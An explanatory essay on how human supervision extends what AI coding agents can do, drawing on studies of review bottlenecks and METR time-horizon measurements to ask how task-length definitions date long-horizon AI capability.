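Suppose that a hospital uses agents to build a payroll system, which would take one programmer a month, and that Maria, an accountant there, looks at the work every day. She could help in several ways:

| What Maria supplies | What she might do |
|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divide the project into 20 pieces, with the overtime rules before the payslips |
| Check | Work out one nurse's pay by hand and find that the night-shift supplement is missing |
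| Missing context | Explain that some staff are still on old contracts, which no file mentions |
| Change of course | Tell the agents to drop the pension module because the hospital is about to buy one |

If the payroll system works at the end of the month, Maria and the agents together can do a month-long project. Whether the agents could do one alone depends on what she contributed. If she only checked pay calculations, good automatic tests might have replaced her. If she also divided the project into 20 pieces and changed its direction twice, the agents may never have done a task longer than one of those pieces.

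### What people do now

In everyday programming, people mostly decide what to do and let the agent work out how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

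People also checked in often. A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each one. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt. When people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight.

The same model rated how well each person seemed to know the task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. A session was a "verified success" if the person apparently got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% at every level from intermediate upwards. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 15% for experts and 4% for novices. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated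 value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Maria's knowledge of payroll may therefore help the agents more than an ability to read their code would.

Anthropic's study can't show which part of a person's expertise helps. The expertise rating combined how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom, so someone could score well by planning, by checking or by supplying facts. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcript, so a person who clearly confirms good results might score higher on both. Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone used the finished work, and it excluded sessions that ran without a person, where agents decide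 the most.

At Google DeepMind, people also steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes in October 2026, although AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company reported this figure itself, and it doesn't distinguish a person who planned a whole change from one who corrected a line, or show how long either took. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of its AI research are becoming automated, but that research as a whole has not significantly sped up.

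OpenAI's published results don't establish that human direction extends the tasks its agents can do from hours to days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two sets of tasks may differ in more than length, and "can carry out" doesn't tell us how often the directed agents succeed.

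### Taking away one job at a time

Researchers could find out which of Maria's jobs the project depends on by repeating it and giving the agents a different one of her jobs each time. In one set of runs, the agents would write the plan and Maria would still do her other jobs. In another, they would check their own work. Suppose they finish eight projects in ten with all of her help, seven when they write the plan, and two when they do the checking. Her checks would then matter far more than her plan.

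It would take some care to separate Maria's checking from the context she supplies. If she rejects a payslip and explains that the old contracts still apply, she has done both. Limiting her to "accept" or "reject" mostly prevents this, because each verdict carries at most one bit of information. Twenty-five verdicts carry about as much information as five random letters, far too little to describe a contract.

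One job can also make up for the loss of another. Maria might reject a piece of work because the plan behind it was bad, and keep rejecting it until the agents changed the plan. Taking away only her planning, or only her checking, might then do little harm, even if taking away both would ruin the project. Researchers would have to test combinations of jobs to detect this. Four jobs make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so ten runs of each would require 160 month-long projects. A smaller experiment could start with agents working alone and add one kind of help at a time.

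Some experiments have already come close to this for a single job. GPT-5.2 solved more problems in the recursive scaffold when researchers gave it hints about how to split them, so decomposition was part of its difficulty. In the November formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic removed human steering during the run but kept the milestones it had supplied. Neither experiment tested missing context, which is probably harder to supply in an ordinary workplace than in mathematics.

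### An hour of attention for a day of work

A month's work is about 160 hours, so each of Maria's 20 pieces would take a programmer eight hours. If she spends an hour on each piece, partly describing what she wants and partly reviewing the result, the project takes 20 hours of her time. If a quarter of the pieces need a second round, it takes 25. In general, the human time is

$$H = n\,c\,(1+q)$$

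where n is the number of pieces, c is the time a person spends on each piece per round, and q is the share of pieces that need a second round.

| Maria's time per piece per round | Total if every piece passes | Total if a quarter need a second round |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| 2 hours | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| 4 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours |
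| 6 hours | 120 hours | 150 hours |
| 8 hours | 160 hours | 200 hours |

With a quarter of the pieces needing a second round, the saving in human time disappears when a round takes 6.4 hours. If rounds take longer, the hospital would use less human time by hiring the programmer.

Review can easily become slow when nobody has planned for it. Google Cloud describes a developer who spent days on a large feature with an agent and produced a change too big for any single reviewer to understand. The team tried to split it up, but the parts depended on each other in ways that blocked merging, and other developers were editing the same files. The change would have been easier to review if someone had divided the work before the agent started.

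Even quick reviews limit how fast a project can go. By Amdahl's law, even if the agents did all their work instantly, Maria's 20 hours of review would limit the project to at most eight times the speed of a programmer working alone. If the pieces must be done in sequence and she reviews one each morning, the project takes 20 working days, as long as the programmer would have taken, so the hospital saves labour but no calendar time. Maria could spend the rest of each day supervising other projects, up to eight in total, if she can switch between them without losing track.

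Agents that can handle longer pieces need fewer checkpoints, but this may save less time than it seems to. Suppose Maria spends half of her hour explaining the piece, which takes the same time whatever its length, and the other half reading the result, which takes time in proportion to its length. If every piece passes the first time, she would spend 50 hours on two-hour pieces, 20 on eight-hour pieces, or 12 on forty-hour pieces. Each total includes ten hours of reading, so it can't fall below ten unless she reads less of the work.

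Checking an agent's work may get harder as its time horizon grows. METR warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. If each failure takes twice as long, the person spends as much time helping as before.

### When reviewers can't keep up

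In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their merged code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records for 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44.

To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once, so we can't tell from the data whether AI caused that too.

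The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an automatic reviewer looked at 84%, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

The company had in effect removed part of the human check, with no obvious damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary, or the automatic reviewers replaced it well enough. But the company didn't choose at random which changes would skip human review, and these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The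 company also suited AI unusually well, with unlimited budgets for coding tools and many new projects. The typical change near the end was only 61 lines long, and a reviewer may need much longer to judge a day's work than to safely check a change that small.

More code changes don't necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared what happened next. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, had these combined effects:

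| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, a single stage looks like this:

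$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here X is the incoming code, H is the human effort and Y is the stage's output, all starting at 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only the code raises it by 21%, and even unlimited code can't raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a very large gain in writing code can become a modest gain in releases.

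The data don't directly show that people hold up releases. Some projects may publish on a fixed schedule, in which case extra work makes each release bigger instead of more frequent. Developers also chose whether to adopt AI, which could bias the results, although the study checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months didn't, so some of the extra software may not have been worth making. Faster review wouldn't fix that, because somebody still has to decide what to build.

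A team can save human time by reserving it for such decisions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who took over a team with a large backlog. Some agents sorted the tasks by complexity, and others wrote code for the easy and medium ones. At first, people reviewed every decision and marked those that needed a person. They then taught the agents to bring them such decisions, group several questions into one message and include the background needed to answer. Over time, the leader gave the agents harder work and spent less time guiding it. Anthropic published the account to promote a product and doesn't report how many hours this saved or how many mistakes got through. The method also depends on agents recognising which decisions are beyond them, and Maria's agents wouldn't ask about the old contracts if they had no sign that these existed.

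### What a time horizon leaves out

An agent's horizon is a poor guide to what it can do under supervision, because METR's tasks involve no exchange with a person. With Maria's help, an agent with a one-day horizon might complete a month-long project. An agent with a one-month horizon might be frustrating to supervise, because it misunderstands corrections or produces work that takes her days to check. METR notes that, unlike its own tasks, most human tasks lasting months require collaboration. Its results therefore don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives an employee.

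METR says that to turn a horizon into an estimate of time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. They could get this from screen recordings or detailed logs. If two agents have the same horizon, one might need 20 hours of Maria's time and the other 100.

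## Do definitions based on task length misdate long-horizon capability?

Ngo's definition of a t-AGI limits only the experts' time, so it applies equally to a team of agents and a single model. If a tree of planners and workers does most year-long projects better than most experts would, it is a one-year AGI by Ngo's definition, even if no session lasts more than an hour.

So the definition doesn't give too late a date if chaining works. People get too late a date when they measure something narrower and treat it as t. They might test a model alone, in a single session, and ignore what a scaffold would add. METR mostly avoids this because it tests agents, although it limits their tokens and time. People might also fit a line to past time horizons and extend it to projects that take months. This assumes agents have to keep improving at longer and longer tasks at the same rate, but with chaining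 they might not need to improve beyond two-week tasks.

Ngo sets costs aside, which can date the capability too early for practical purposes. A system could meet the definition before many people could afford to use it. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Companies also set goals by task length. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" because its agents could do a few days' research under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Doing a few days' work under direction is a lower standard than the one on Ngo's scale, which requires the AI to do the task itself.

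### How late would the trend be?

Suppose a project takes one person L hours, and agents that can do tasks of T hours can complete it by chaining. If the time horizon doubles every d months, anyone who waits for the horizon itself to reach L will expect the project too late by

$$\text{delay} = d \cdot \log_2\frac{L}{T}$$

A 2,000-hour project is about a year's work and 25 times as long as an 80-hour task. If an AI that is competent at 80-hour tasks can complete such a project, a definition that requires a 2,000-hour horizon would date the capability about 4.6 doublings too late. That is 19 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 17 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

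If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, on the latest trend it would reach 80 hours in March 2027 and 2,000 hours at the end of July 2028. If we require 80% success instead, and the old fivefold ratio between the two horizons holds, both dates would be about eight months later, but the gap between them would stay the same.

The size of the error depends on how long the pieces have to be:

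| Task length that agents must manage | Doublings from there to 2,000 hours | Delay at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.0 | 29 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months |
| 80 hours | 4.6 | 17 months |
| 667 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 2,000 hours | 0 | none |

The row for 667 hours reflects Cotra's doubt about planning. If planning always takes a third as long as the project, and agents can't split the planning into shorter tasks, they must be able to do 667-hour tasks before they can start. The trend's date would then be only six months late. Nobody has measured which row is right, and the answer probably varies by type of project.

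### How well does anyone know the horizon?

The 40 hours and the 3.6 months come from METR's November update, as Faisal reported it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

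The dating is difficult partly because long tasks are scarce. Cotra counted only 19 software tasks in METR's earlier suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few tasks, a few results can change the estimate substantially. METR's range for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling rate.

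The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error would move the July 2028 date by about two months. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

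If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, that could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they had. Fithian found that, above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises by a similar amount with each doubling of human time, which gives some support for measuring task length in doublings. But the analysis doesn't show that this continues for tasks that take a year.

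### Other ways to measure the same project

One commenter responded to Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that horizons are 20 times longer on easily checked software by suggesting a different measure, the decomposed time horizon. This is the number of hours each person would need to work on a task if the supply of people were unlimited. The commenter thought that Greenblatt's long projects might count as a few days or a week on this measure, instead of months or a year.

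This argument fits well with a project in which agents have to rewrite an old accounting program in a new programming language, with the original program and thousands of tests to work from. One engineer would need 2,000 hours. A newcomer could take on one failing test at a time, running the old program to see what the new code should do. The commenter expected a giant team working this way to write poor code and make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and pointed out that agents fail in much the same way.

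How short could each person's shift be? Suppose that a newcomer needs r hours to catch up before doing anything useful. By the relay formula, shifts of T hours multiply the total labour by T/(T − r). If the project may use at most c times the normal labour, then

$$T \ge \frac{c}{c-1}\,r$$

With r = 16 hours, doubling the labour allows shifts of 32 hours, or four working days. Ten times the labour allows shifts of 17.8 hours.

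Greenblatt's version of the measure caps labour at about 100 times the normal amount and requires the AI to have only a 50% chance of matching the team. In the accounting example, the cap brings the shift down to 16 hours and ten minutes, of which each worker would spend two days reading and ten minutes making progress.

In this simple model, the result depends much more on the time it takes to catch up than on the exact limit. The model leaves out planning, mistakes and conflicting changes, all of which would make very short shifts less practical.

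Cotra's METR colleague Tom proposed using team time instead, the calendar time a large team would need. If 100 hours of the accounting project can't be split up and 100 engineers share the other 1,900, then by Amdahl's law they would finish in 119 hours, or about three working weeks.

| Measure | Length of the accounting project |
|---|---|
| Solo time | 2,000 hours |
| Team time, with 100 engineers | 119 hours |
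| Decomposed time horizon, with up to 100 times the labour | about 16 hours |
| Decomposed time horizon, with unlimited labour | seconds, in principle |

If the team stays within the labour limit, the decomposed horizon can't be longer than the team time, because nobody works for longer than the team does. It can be much shorter, because people can also work one after another. Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of repairs, each depending on the last, but a newcomer can catch up in an hour. A team would still need 2,000 hours, but each worker could hand over after a few hours. Judging projects by team time would therefore exclude some that agents could complete by handovers alone.

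Ngo's post already includes something close to team time. It defines a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

Team time would also explain how a steady trend in solo time could suddenly speed up. According to Cotra, solo time and team time were very similar in METR's suite while its longest tasks took about 20 hours. They can diverge on longer projects. Going from an eight-hour task that one person does best alone to the accounting project takes eight doublings of solo time but fewer than four of team time. If AI progresses steadily in team time, at 3.6 months per doubling, it would get there in 14 months, compared with 29 months at the same rate in solo time. Cotra concluded that if Tom was right, solo-time horizons should start growing faster than exponentially around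 early 2026.

Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the commenter's measure would give a horizon of a few days, but he doubted this would make forecasting easier. A one-week horizon on the decomposed scale could mean AI speeds up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. Forecasters would have to know how much of the research people could do in such short shifts to predict the effect. He also thought AI might become superhuman at leaving notes and picking up where another copy stopped, in which case relays of people would be a poor comparison.

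His simpler alternative was to report the ordinary time horizon separately for each kind of task, which is also much easier to measure. At Greenblatt's limit, a full test of the accounting project could take 200,000 hours of human labour, or 100 people working for a year.

### Success half the time, or more often than people?

A t-AGI has to do better than experts, but METR's usual horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. These standards can give very different dates, because people also fail at long tasks.

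*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records of human attempts to find the longest tasks at which an AI succeeds more often than people do. For GPT-5, that length was about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The new measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continue, AI would match people on month-long tasks in December 2026 but wouldn't reach 50% success on them until November 2030.

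The dates are so far apart because the method also extrapolates the human results. It predicts that people would succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of month-long ones, so an AI that succeeded at 10% of month-long tasks would count as better than people despite failing at the other 90%.

This comparison is closer to Ngo's definition than a fixed 50% is, but 3% is hardly a fair estimate of how often professionals succeed. METR considers its human results weak because the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and the suite contained no tasks longer than about a day. The choice of baseline also affects the dates. In a faster-than-exponential version of the trend, AI overtakes people at every task length in September 2026 using the measured baseline, or in April 2027 if people would really succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks. METR's own trend has sped up since, so 2030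 is out of date.

### When the date is too early

Finishing the accounting project, which is a year's work, doesn't make an AI a one-year AGI. Ngo's definition requires it to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, and very few of those tasks come with thousands of tests and a finished example to copy. Anyone who treats success on such a project as general competence at year-long tasks will expect that competence sooner than it arrives.

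The error can be as large as the one from ignoring chaining. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's benchmark with data from real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, which would take 18 to 19 months at METR's latest rate. The true delay may be longer, since Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

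Naam had to infer some of the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a broader index. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that 50%-success horizons for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than METR's.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. That is roughly ten times the 16 minutes Naam estimated for 80% success. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

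Other tests also give reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

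Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. Scoring an argument doesn't take months, so a lack of long-horizon ability probably doesn't explain the result. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have no reliable trend to extrapolate.

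If Greenblatt's factor of 20 still holds, the current horizon for easily checked programming is about 300 times as long as the two or three hours that OpenAI's internal research tasks suggest. The gap is more than eight doublings, or two and a half years of progress, so no single date for "month-long tasks" could be right for both kinds of work.

### Could models simply generalise?

A model might also learn to do long tasks without anyone splitting them into shorter ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued for this in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*.

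Ngo called his forecast "very haphazard". He put the models of 2023 at one second and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, making models coherent over several days in six or seven years. His rate was quite good. It means doubling every 5.4 months, which is faster than the trend METR later measured up to 2025 and slower than the latest one. METR's one-week horizon arrived about three years ahead of his forecast largely because he started from one second, his figure for most cognitive tasks, when models were already much further ahead at software.

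Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then accelerate, for two reasons. He thought a model that had become really good at all tasks of 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) would need only a little more scaling and tuning to do much longer ones. He also thought it could do much of the work of AI research, so the next improvement would come sooner.

The first reason rests on a good intuition. Someone who has learned to notice mistakes, keep track of a goal and change a failing plan during one week can use the same skills in the next. People don't need a separate education for every length of project. If models learn these skills from short tasks, developers can do most of their training on short tasks and add a little on long ones. Kokotajlo estimated that this would take about 10²⁹ computing operations. He thought that Cotra, Christiano and others were assuming about 10³⁶, ten million times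 as many, because they expected models to need a lot of training on long tasks.

Both generalisation and chaining would make a straight trend too late, but they lead to different predictions about what agents can do:

| | If agents rely on chaining | If skills generalise |
|---|---|---|
| What extends the same model's reach | Better handovers, checkers and plans | Further training, in the same scaffold |
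| One continuous session instead of many short ones | Long projects mostly fail | Long projects still succeed |
| Projects that are hard to split | Little benefit | Success soon after similar shorter tasks |
| People on short shifts | Could do the same projects | May fail where the AI succeeds |

The evidence so far doesn't fully fit either account. Anthropic's agents lost track of the Fermat project until the team moved them to a platform that divided the work into cards. Chaining would predict this, though other changes may have helped. But Claude Opus 4.6 could build software for more than two hours without the stages that earlier models had needed, which looks more like generalisation. The weak results on judgement count against a strong version of generalisation, since skill at checkable tasks hasn't carried over completely even to short tasks of other kinds.

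The shape of the trend doesn't settle the question either. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that keeps accelerating. The doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to under four. Kokotajlo predicted an acceleration, but chaining or AI that speeds up AI research could also produce one. Newsroom America describes a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

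Kokotajlo recognised that his forecast would be hard to test in time. The two forecasts for 2025 were only 25 and 100 seconds, and he said they wouldn't differ strongly until it was "pretty much too late". His forecast was also about systems that could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of a given length. Models that still fail at some half-hour tasks may therefore not have reached his 2,000-second mark, even though they can do a week's programming.

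Projects that nobody can split would be the best test, because chaining can't help agents complete them sooner. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on such work would need a 160-hour horizon to complete a month-long project. That is two doublings, or about seven months at METR's latest rate. If agents complete these projects much sooner than that, without any new way of dividing the work, Kokotajlo's explanation will look much stronger.
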